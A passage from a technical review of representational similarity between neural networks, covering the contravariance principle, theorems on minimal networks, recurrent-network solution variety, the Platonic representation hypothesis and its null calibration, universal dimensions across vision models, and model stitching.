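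Two other projects report similar results. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates several language models' activations into a common space and trains one SAE there. On the same input, any two models share about 24 of their 32 active entries, including pairs where one model wasn't used to train the SAE. Some of this agreement presumably comes from the translation step. In vision, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reuses a frozen dictionary for CLIP, but needs an extra decoder for the parts of CLIP's activations that the shared entries don't capture.

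An entry that two models share can respond to similar text in both but have rather different effects on what they predict next. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each entry was tied to a model's input and how strongly it affected the model's output. Between models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48.

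## Whether harder tasks make networks more alike

Hermann and Lampinen found less agreement between networks that had learned harder features. Some neuroscientists who use neural networks as models of the brain expect the opposite. They argue that a hard task leaves few ways to succeed, so two systems that succeed at it will probably work in similar ways.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins call this idea the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021; published in a journal in 2024). They contrast telling two simple shapes apart on a gray background with sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Many different networks can do the first task, but far fewer can do the second. The principle would explain why networks trained only to classify photographs are good at predicting how neurons in the monkey visual system respond.

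Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, and they accept that this definition makes their principle a tautology.

The two tiny XOR networks show how an extra requirement rules out solutions. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons must compute AND as well as XOR. The AND–OR network can do this, but the detector network can't, because its hidden activations are the same for 00 and 11. The hidden layers of any two networks that succeed must predict each other perfectly. Each output is a weighted sum of the two neurons, so the two outputs are enough to work out both activations. With XOR alone, linear predictivity between the two networks was only 1/3.

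This depends on the layer having no more neurons than it needs, because in a wider layer the two outputs leave most directions unconstrained. Cao and Yamins accept a version of this point, since they expect their approach to work best when a network is just large enough for its task.

Having fewer solutions also doesn't guarantee that networks will be more alike on average. If most solutions to an easy task are nearly identical, and a harder task rules those out, the remaining solutions will differ more on average. Similarity depends on which solutions training tends to find as well as how many exist. Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic, and expect similarity only in the respects that matter for the task.

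### What "harder" can mean

By Cao and Yamins's definition, computing XOR is not harder than reading a single bit, because a network that outputs only the XOR can't output the bit. Outputting both the XOR and the bit is harder than outputting either one. The toy finding doesn't contradict the principle, because "harder" means something different in each.

In the toy experiments, a feature is harder if it takes more nonlinear computation. For Cao and Yamins, a task is harder if it places more constraints on the network. Researchers also call a single input hard if models tend to misclassify it or disagree about it. Training on ImageNet probably involves all three kinds of difficulty, so people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

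### The principle as a theorem

Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems about networks whose neurons use ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. They measure how hard a task is for a given layer by the number of neurons whose nonlinearity the task requires. A ReLU neuron counts as used if some inputs switch it on and others switch it off, and if the next layer depends on its output. A neuron that is on for every input only passes along a weighted sum, and one that is always off contributes nothing, so the network needs neither as a nonlinear unit. The difficulty $m$ is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the given architecture can reach a chosen level of error.

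Their first theorem assumes that a linear map (plus a constant) converts network A's activations into network B's at two adjacent layers, measured just before the nonlinearity. If the earlier layer of A has $d$ neurons, then

$$\text{share of A's neurons with an exact counterpart in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

A neuron's exact counterpart in another network has the same activation up to scale. The proof for ReLU relies on the bend in a neuron's response where it switches on. A linear map that loses no information can't remove a bend, so the used neurons in the two networks must bend at the same inputs. If a task needs 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80% of the layer's neurons have exact counterparts.

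The second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last layer under comparison. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant neurons, then every earlier layer under comparison also matches neuron by neuron. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". They prove it for all weights except a set so small that randomly drawn weights would almost never fall in it.

The proof relies heavily on minimality, and also on two other assumptions. The first is that trained weights fall outside the exceptional set. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so it could in principle favor that set, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would. The second is that the networks match at the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues showed that even nearly equal output probabilities don't guarantee this.

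A small mismatch can also grow on the way back. Let $e$ be the error in the linear match at the last layer, and $L$ the largest factor by which the error can grow from one layer to the layer before it. The share of neurons that match with an accuracy of at least $\theta$, in a layer of width $d$ that lies $k$ layers back, is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2L^{2k}}{(1-\theta)^2d}.$$

With $e = 0.1$, $L = 2$, $\theta = 0.9$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the theorem's lower bound is 99.6% one layer back and 74% four layers back. Five layers back, it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated $L$ for real architectures, so it is unclear how many layers back the bound remains informative in practice.

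The theorems guarantee almost nothing about Hermann and Lampinen's binary task. XOR needs at most two hidden neurons, so the first theorem guarantees counterparts for at most two neurons in a layer of 64, or about 3%. The theorems also don't guarantee a high raw RSA or CKA score, which is what the toy experiments measured.

Yamins and Nayebi think large networks may be closer to minimal. A network with far more weights than it needs can still use most of the neurons in each layer, and language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. This is a reasonable argument that large networks use their neurons, but weaker evidence that the task requires those particular neurons, since a different network might manage with fewer. Yamins and Nayebi suggest testing this by pruning neurons or retraining networks with narrower layers.

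### Giving one network more tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested whether more constraints make representations more alike. Park defined seven geometric tasks on the coordinates of 5,075 cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether one lies inside a triangle of others. Park then trained small Transformers using only code numbers for the cities and the correct answers, without the coordinates.

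Networks trained on a single task had quite different representations, sometimes even when they shared the task and differed only in their random seed. Networks trained on two tasks had much higher CKA with each other, including pairs with no task in common. For pairs without a shared task, the average CKA leveled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks in three of the four layers that Park compared. Differences between seeds also shrank. Poor learning doesn't explain the low scores of the single-task networks, which were also highly accurate. (Park left out one task that the networks could not learn by itself.)

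This result supports the view that more constraints increase agreement, and goes beyond the contravariance principle, which concerns networks that solve the same task. But all seven tasks depend on the same coordinates, and Park could decode them from most of the single-task networks. When a network learned all seven tasks, the map of the world appeared in its largest principal components. Extra tasks may therefore raise CKA partly by increasing the variance of a feature the networks already shared. The experiment also used only one architecture and three seeds per combination of tasks.

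### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time, feeding their hidden activations from each step into the next. Neuroscientists train them on versions of laboratory tasks, and many have assumed that one trained network is typical of the rest.

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) point out that a more complex task might allow more algorithms or impose more constraints, so one can't tell in advance whether its solutions will vary more or less. They trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must then wait for the length of the gap between them before responding. Some networks timed both intervals with the same sequence of activity, while others used separate sequences. The two kinds performed equally well in training but behaved differently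 on longer intervals. However, each task produced only a few types of solution.

Other tasks produce almost no variety. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks, with different random seeds and starting weight sizes, to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 learned the same solution, in which the running total corresponds to a position along a line of nearly steady states. Each network's activations could be predicted almost perfectly from another's.

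Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for activity that could predict the first solution's activity, excluding activity that directly drives the output. These networks solved the task with oscillations instead of steady states. The task therefore allowed other solutions, and the 40 networks agreed because ordinary training favors a simple one. Across the study's tasks, the alternative solutions sometimes did better under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. Agreement between trained networks is weak evidence that a task has only one solution, unless someone has searched for others in this way.

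Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on difficulty in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 per condition, and stopped training at a similar error. They made tasks harder by adding parallel copies of the task, making the network remember something for longer, or requiring an extra output. These changes mostly add constraints, so the study tests the contravariance principle more directly than the toy experiments do.

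| What Huang and colleagues compared | How they compared it | Effect of a harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | the rule that best predicts the next activations from the current ones, allowing for rotation | more alike |
| Behavior | the spread of the networks' errors when trials or delays were twice as long | more alike |
| Weights | the distance between weights after the best reordering of neurons | less alike |
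| Representations | SVCCA, a score based on canonical correlation analysis | no consistent pattern |

Huang and colleagues think recurrent networks should be compared by their dynamics, because these networks compute by changing their activations over time. SVCCA treats each moment as a separate input and ignores the order, which is a good reason to prefer the dynamics measure here. RSA and CKA also ignore order when researchers apply them to separate moments. So the study supports the principle for dynamics but does not show that representational similarity scores rise with task difficulty.

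Harder tasks also changed the networks more during training. When Huang and colleagues increased the amount of feature learning directly, the dynamics became more alike and the weights less alike, as with harder tasks. A network can solve an easy task largely with its initial random features, which differ between runs, but must learn new ones to solve a hard task. Networks trained on hard tasks might therefore converge partly because they move further from their starting points, whether or not hard tasks have fewer solutions.

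When the researchers kept the amount of feature learning constant, wider networks were more alike in dynamics, behavior and weights. This result fits poorly with the argument that networks are less alike when more solutions are available, because a wider network can do everything a narrower one can and so has more possible solutions. If the amount of feature learning is not kept constant, widening networks can make them rely more on their random features, and their dynamics may then become less alike.

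Umar and Laio found that one group of networks can outperform another and still have less similar representations. Training history can also have a lasting effect on representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different histories then received the same training for 10,000 updates. They reached nearly the same accuracy, 98.6% and 98.5% on average, but their representations still differed measurably.

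Even within one set of networks, some parts of the solution can be more consistent than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every run, a largely separate group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm. The neurons shared by the three faster rhythms varied from run to run, as did the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms. The training objective depended only on the rhythm of the average activity, so the networks could differ in these ways.

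### Different ways to be minimal

The word "minimal" is also ambiguous. Braun and colleagues' two minimum-norm solutions generally had different similarity tables, and the difference can be much larger in recurrent networks. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that must remember a number and reproduce it after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in one activity pattern throughout the delay. The solution with the least activity passes the number along a chain of many patterns, amplifying it along the way.

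With $N$ neurons and a delay of $\tau$, the total activity can't fall below $\tau/N$, and a long chain comes within a factor of about $\pi$ of this limit, so using more neurons allows lower activity. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are close to minimal because this saves energy, but in this task, a network that kept its activity low to save energy would use a more elaborate circuit. Such circuits are also very sensitive to noise, so a real brain would probably compromise. Two systems under different pressures could both be efficient and still have little in common.

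### Images and sentences on which models disagree

A single score for a set of inputs can't show whether networks agree more on easy inputs than on hard ones. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) score each input separately. They rotate every model's activations to match a common average as closely as possible, recompute the average, and repeat until it stabilizes. They then apply the same rotations to the models' activations for new inputs. An input's score is the average cosine similarity between the models' rotated activations for it.

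For 21 vision models trained with labels, the score was higher for images typical of their category and for images that more of the models labeled the same way, whether or not the label was right. Images with low scores tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Convolutional networks disagreed with one another on much the same images as vision transformers did, but scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones. The scores had no significant relation to how easily people remember, name or recognize an image, so they reflect difficulty for models more than for people.

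Language models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Saha and colleagues compared the models' representations of six-word sentences and found them more similar for predictable sentences. The correlation between predictability and similarity was 0.19 after adjusting for word frequency and other properties.

These results don't directly test contravariance, because the test inputs change while the models' training tasks stay the same. The results may partly reflect the models' shared training on labels, which encourages every model to separate the categories. A typical image probably lies close to the center of its category in each model, so its high score could come mostly from its category, even if the models represent its other details differently.

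The results complicate Cao and Yamins's advice to use challenging material both to train networks and to compare them with brains. Challenging training may make networks more alike, but challenging test images will probably lower the measured agreement. Lower agreement could still be useful if the aim is to tell models apart.

### Whether both views can be right

The two views are largely compatible. A network can often compute a hard feature through many different intermediate steps, and each additional requirement can rule out some of them. It is still unclear which effect is larger in networks trained on photographs or text, since these networks must learn both harder features and more of them.

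If those networks are far from minimal, the theorems barely constrain them, but the networks may still resemble each other. Hermann and Lampinen suggested that a very wide layer contains neurons from several solutions to XOR at once. Huang and colleagues' wider networks could be more alike for a similar reason. Large networks would then be alike because each mixes many solutions, not because few solutions exist.

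An experiment with bit strings could separate these explanations. Networks would be trained to output one, two, four or eight features of a string, with each set containing the smaller ones. In some networks all the features would be single bits, and in others all would be XORs. The labels would contain no noise, and layer widths would range from the narrowest that gives perfect accuracy on new strings to several hundred neurons. The comparison should use linear predictivity in both directions and a layer before the last hidden one. The last hidden layer must carry the outputs, so it would automatically become more alike across networks as the number of outputs grew.

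If additional constraints make networks more alike, predictivity should rise with the number of features, most clearly in narrow layers. If the nonlinearity of a feature reduces agreement by itself, the XOR networks should remain less alike than the single-bit networks even at the narrowest width. If wide networks agree because they mix many solutions, agreement should fall as layers widen beyond the minimum, then rise again once they are wide enough to hold most of the solutions.

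## What similarity scores show about large pretrained networks

Researchers can check the findings from toy experiments only indirectly on networks trained on millions of photographs or web pages, because nobody specified those networks' features. Most of the relevant measurements come from papers on the debate over whether large networks become more alike as they become more capable.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

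*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. Part of its evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models on about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model receives the pictures, the language model receives the captions, and a similarity score measures how far the two models agree on which items are alike. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher similarity scores with the vision models.

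Comparing a vision model given pictures with a language model given their captions is a harder test than comparing two vision models, because a picture and its caption share no pixels that could make even untrained networks look alike.

Huh and colleagues argued that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them, which is close to the contravariance principle. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to converge on.

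### How width and depth inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher than smaller ones even if none of them have anything in common. Larger models usually have wider layers, and for a fixed number of inputs, wider layers raise CKA even between unrelated activations. Width also inflates the score when two networks share something. In a simple model of two noisy layers with a common signal, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, however weak the signal is.

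Larger models tend to have more layers. Because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Even if every score is due to chance, the highest of 2,304 will usually be larger than the highest of 144.

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose, null calibration, compares the real score with scores for shuffled pairings. They keep one model's activations in order and shuffle the rows of the other's, so that a picture of a harbor might end up with a caption about a beetle. This destroys any real correspondence but leaves the widths and the number of inputs unchanged. After a few hundred shuffles, they take the 95th percentile of all the scores, including the real one, as a threshold $c$. They then rescale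 the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right).$$

A raw CKA of 0.70 becomes 0.63 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.25 if it is 0.60. When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffle is applied to every layer at once, and the highest score from that shuffle is used in setting the threshold. The threshold then accounts for the advantage of having more layers to choose from.

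### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. They used global scores such as CKA, which depend on the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and local scores, which depend only on each input's nearest neighbors. The main local score is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbors that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. For unrelated models this share is about 1%, regardless of their width.

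The table shows how strongly each score rose with the language model's capability, measured by the correlation across pairs. The Procrustes scores, which measure how well the activations match after the best rotation, come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

| Score | Kind | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
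| Procrustes | global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Ten nearest neighbors | local | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity but hardly affected the growth in shared neighbors. The results were similar for video and text. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so its raw correlation of 0.65 presumably came mostly from choosing the best pair of layers.

All 204 pairs were still more similar than shuffled pairs on both kinds of score. The global scores therefore show that vision and language models have something in common, but give little evidence that they have more in common as they improve. Liu and colleagues' work on superposition is another reason to distrust trends in CKA with network size, because compression alone can lower the scores of narrower networks.

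RSA is less affected by network width. Its score for unrelated networks stayed near zero however wide they were, although choosing the highest-scoring layers would still inflate it. The published comparison of trends does not include RSA, so it doesn't show whether RSA scores between these models rise with capability.

When two networks receive the same photographs, a calibrated score above zero is weak evidence that they learned the same features. Two untrained networks would probably score above zero too, because the shuffling used for calibration also destroys the similarity that comes from the photographs themselves. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, without the clusters and near-duplicates of real photographs.

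Shared neighbors are also weaker evidence of shared features than they may seem. Suppose the 1,024 inputs cover 32 subjects with 32 inputs each, and two models both group the inputs by subject but arrange those within each subject at random. Both models then draw an input's ten nearest neighbors from the same 31 candidates, so the lists have on average 10/31, or 32%, in common, compared with about 1% if the models arranged all the inputs at random.

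### Agreement on relations and on distances

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also argued that networks do not converge on how near those inputs are. They tested this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs, and found no agreement for most pairs of networks after calibration. This test is rather weak because, with so narrow a definition of closeness, almost every input in any wide network counts as far from every other, so there is little left to compare.

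*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between neighbor scores and CKA changes two things at once. The neighbor score is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and depends on the sizes of similarities. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global score that ignores the sizes of distances. The score is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length.

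You et al. used the same number of models and the same calibration. The tree score generally rose with model size, as the neighbor score did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. They conclude that convergence extends to global structure. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half the tree. The high correlation may partly reflect this overlap, and the evidence for global convergence is weaker than the score's name suggests.

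Their test of distances is more informative. They counted each shared link in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_1 - \log d_2|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, as 0.39 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when $\tau$ is 0.01.

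At these three settings, the neighbor score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 6%. Some decline is inevitable because a stricter rule lowers the weight of any mismatch, but both scores' rise with model size also flattened. The percentages suggest that the lengths of shared links typically differ by about 10%, though calibration makes this only a rough estimate. The size of that disagreement depends on how much the distances vary to begin with, and they may vary little in wide layers.

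The two papers agree that networks share relations between inputs more than exact distances, but they differ on how far those relations extend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for similarity in a lattice, a kind of partial ordering. Under the Platonic hypothesis, networks agree at the top of the lattice, but the main evidence for it, neighbor overlap, is a criterion near the bottom.

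The toy results suggest two reasons why networks might share relations but not distances. The networks may have the same features but give them different amounts of variance, or they may have only their largest features in common. Neither the neighbor score nor the tree score can distinguish these cases.

### Dimensions that recur across vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they used the layer just before the output to compute a table of similarities between photographs. They then approximated each table as $WW^{\mathsf T}$, where $W$ has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights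 to animals and near-zero weights to everything else.

The researchers paired the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model. They defined a dimension's universality as its average squared cosine similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, corrected by shuffling. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on a single model matched at a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions scored well below what the method can reach.

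Image pixels, random noise and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale. Unlike shuffling, these controls show that the recurring dimensions do not come simply from similarities among the pictures.

For each of 1,059 dimensions, human raters judged what the 64 highest-weighted photographs had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by concept, either alone or together with visual appearance. Purely visual dimensions, such as those for color or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality. Differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth.

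But model-specific dimensions contribute about as much to a model's geometry as universal ones do. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, the loss of accuracy in the reconstructed similarity table was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was (a median correlation of 0.08 within models). A raw RSA or CKA score mixes both kinds of dimension, so two models could share many concepts and still have only a moderate score. In the toy networks, too, unshared variance made two networks with the same hard features look dissimilar.

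A model's average universality also had no reliable correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). This result does not support the Platonic hypothesis within vision, but it is not strong evidence against it either, because universality measures how typical a model is of these 162, and an unusually good model could score low by differing from the majority. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the monkey visual system (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76).

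### Shared data and shared tasks

Pretrained models may have similar representations simply because they were trained on the same data for the same tasks. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effects of overlap in training data and in tasks. The final version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), covers models from small classifiers to large language models. Greater overlap of either kind generally went with greater similarity, though the evidence was weaker for language generation than for image and text classification. In vision, an image altered to fool one model was more likely to fool another if the two had similar representations.

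It is harder to judge how independent large pretrained networks are than to judge this for toy networks. Two toy networks with different random seeds share their data and task, but the experimenter knows exactly what they share. Large models may share training data that the experimenter doesn't know about, so agreement between them could reflect the structure of the world, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, or the common contents of their training sets.

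Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. Architecture made no significant difference among models trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and neither did training on a much larger version of ImageNet. The task may still have an effect. Among 25 copies of ResNet-50 that learned different tasks from the same pictures, those trained to recognize objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained to remove noise had the least universal ones. Average universality for each group of tasks was between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the full collection of models. Many models in that collection learned to classify objects, so dimensions useful for classifying objects had more chances to recur.

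The content of the training data can also matter. In a separate comparison of four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.06, compared with about 0.10 for those trained on varied objects. ImageNet and its larger version both contain a wide variety of objects, which may be why switching between them made so little difference.

### Agreement by layer and during training

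Comparing networks that differ only in their random seeds avoids some of these complications. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) did this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* for four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. The average Procrustes score was 145% higher than in untrained networks in the first half of the network and 494% higher in the second half, although training changed the very first layers little.

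Individual neurons also matched to some extent. Randomly rotating one network's activations lowered the scores based on matching neurons, which would not happen if the networks shared only a space of activations. In vision transformers, the rotation did not change these scores.

The researchers also tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. The early layers agreed about as well as before, but the later layers agreed less, and they agreed least on the image sets where the networks were least accurate. A high score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that the late layers will agree on unusual ones.

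Most of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked. Small language models behaved similarly. Agreement between copies of Pythia 160M peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then leveled off or fell slightly, while the models kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the agreement mainly to shared inputs and architecture, and they take its early appearance as evidence against the idea that networks agree because hard tasks leave few solutions. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern, which supports their explanation at least in showing that agreement doesn't require labels.

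The timing is not decisive evidence, because one pass through ImageNet covers about 1.3 million photographs, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task. Scores that give more weight to high-variance features would also change little if the networks later learned more low-variance features, whether or not they learned the same ones. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss such changes.

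### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

The toy definition of an easy feature, one that a single linear layer can read from the input, is too narrow for photographs. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, developed a graded version. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from the layer before its output with a learned dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder would. For each feature, they measured how much information about it a linear readout could recover from each layer, averaged these amounts, and subtracted the average from 1. The resulting complexity score is low for features that are readable from the first layers onward and high for those readable only at the end.

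The simple features included colors, lines, sky, sea, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Simple features mostly passed unchanged through the connections that skip layers, while the network built up complex ones gradually.

Several results resemble those from the toy tasks. More complex features generally took longer to learn, with a correlation of about 0.5 between complexity and learning time. By the end of training, they also tended to contribute less to the network's decisions, though this tendency was absent after the first pass through the data.

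Complex features contribute less than simple ones in an ImageNet classifier, where many features compete to influence the same outputs. In Lampinen and colleagues' multi-task networks, by contrast, the hard feature had little variance but fully controlled its own output. The ImageNet classifier is closer to Hermann and Lampinen's single-label binary task, in which an easy feature could displace a hard one.

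Fel and colleagues also found that the most important features became simpler during training, meaning that the network came to compute them in earlier layers. A feature's complexity therefore depends partly on training. If two networks share a simple feature, it may have been simple from the start, or it may have become simple in both because it was useful.

### Which toy findings hold at scale

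Two of the findings from toy experiments have had a reasonable test on large networks. Kapoor and colleagues and *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* both show that the choice of test inputs also affects the scores of pretrained models. The high similarity of untrained networks mostly does not carry over, since training made ImageNet networks much more alike outside the first layers. The choice of score may explain part of this difference, because Hermann and Lampinen used RSA and the ImageNet study did not.

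These studies did not test whether large networks agree less about harder features. The scores for the 25 copies of ResNet-50 are not such a test, because they measure agreement with 161 other models, most of which learned something else. A proper test would compare the agreement between two networks trained on the same hard task with the agreement between two trained on the same easy task.

These studies also did not test whether a large model can lack a hard feature and still score high against a model that has it, as the easy-only toy networks did. Such a test would require two large models with a known difference in what they compute.

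The most important open question is whether large models converge mainly on simple features. None of these studies tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. ImageNet networks agree most in early layers, and their agreement develops early in training. Simple features are also available in early layers and learned early. This pattern would be expected if networks agreed mainly on simple features, but the measurements of agreement and of simple features come from different networks, and nobody matched them feature by feature.

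The recurring dimensions in vision models mostly concern kinds of object, and dimensions for color or texture are no more universal than average. This does not show that the models share complex features, because a concept can be easy to compute. Sky and sea are concepts to a human rater, for example, but both were among the simple features in the ResNet-50. The 50 dimensions also describe only the main patterns in each model's similarity table, so a complex feature with little variance would probably not appear among them.

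Researchers could combine the two methods by measuring the complexity of each feature in one network, then testing how well a separately trained network's activations predict that feature on new images. Scoring the features one at a time would keep those with high variance from dominating the result. Repeating the test with an untrained network would show how much of each feature is predictable without any learning. If the trained network improved on this baseline for simple features but hardly at all for complex ones, the reported convergence would be mostly on simple features.

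## Stitching, interventions and known algorithms as tests of shared features

Similarity scores compare two networks' activations but don't measure how the networks use them. Model stitching tests this by running part of one network on the other's activations.

### How stitching works

1. Choose a layer in each of two trained networks, the sender and the receiver, and freeze all their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to and including the chosen one, and the receiver's layers after its own chosen one.
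3. Join the two parts with a connector, usually a linear map plus a constant. In convolutional networks, the connector applies the same map at every position in the image.
4. Train only the connector, usually to get the labels right, then measure the combined network's accuracy on new inputs.

If the combined network is as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers call the layers compatible. This means the sender's layer holds the information the receiver's remaining layers need, in a form a simple connector can convert.

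The two XOR networks pass this test in both directions. A connector from the AND–OR network can compute OR minus AND, feed the result to one of the detector network's neurons and set the other to zero. The detector network's output is then correct for all four inputs. Stitching therefore detects the XOR feature that a CKA of 0.2 did not reveal, but misses the difference in intermediate features.

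### Distant layers and random clusters

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of layers in each to every block in the others. A sender layer worked with almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, however far apart the two were. They had expected each layer to be compatible with one or two layers at a similar depth. Connectors between trained and random networks mostly failed, so the connectors were not solving the task by themselves.

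Late layers may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or the connector may feed the receiver unfamiliar activations that happen to produce the right labels. Hernandez and colleagues favored the second explanation, but their check of it was inconclusive.

A little algebra shows how easy the task can be for a connector. Suppose the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each of ten classes, with linearly independent centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{10}$. For each class $c$, pick any activation pattern $t_c$ that the receiver classifies as $c$. Some matrix $W$ then satisfies

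$$W\mu_c = t_c \quad\text{for every class } c,$$

and the stitched network will be accurate. It doesn't matter which features the sender used to form the clusters.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, confirmed this by replacing a sender network's activations with clusters of random numbers. They stitched the clusters into a receiver network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 4 to 5% when the clusters entered before either of the first two blocks, 97% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onward. The receiver's accuracy on photographs was 76%.

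They also stitched a sender trained only on plain patches of color to a receiver trained only on gray handwritten digits. Each color stood for a digit, and the stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits.

The labels taught these connectors to pair colors with digits. Researchers don't normally use stitching this way, but Smith and colleagues did so to make sure that no information about shape could leak through the sender. They also ran the normal version, on pictures in which each digit always had the same background color. A sender trained to recognize color was again compatible with a receiver trained to recognize digits, so the problem of the red balls and blue boxes also arises in a test of behavior.

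### Training the connector to match activations

A connector can instead learn to reproduce the receiver's own activations, without labels. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, call this direct matching. They compared the two ways of training a connector on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, using CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each method passed two tests: Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding a layer's counterpart in another network, and an easier test of matching a layer to itself.

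| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different networks, ResNet | Different networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector trained on labels | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

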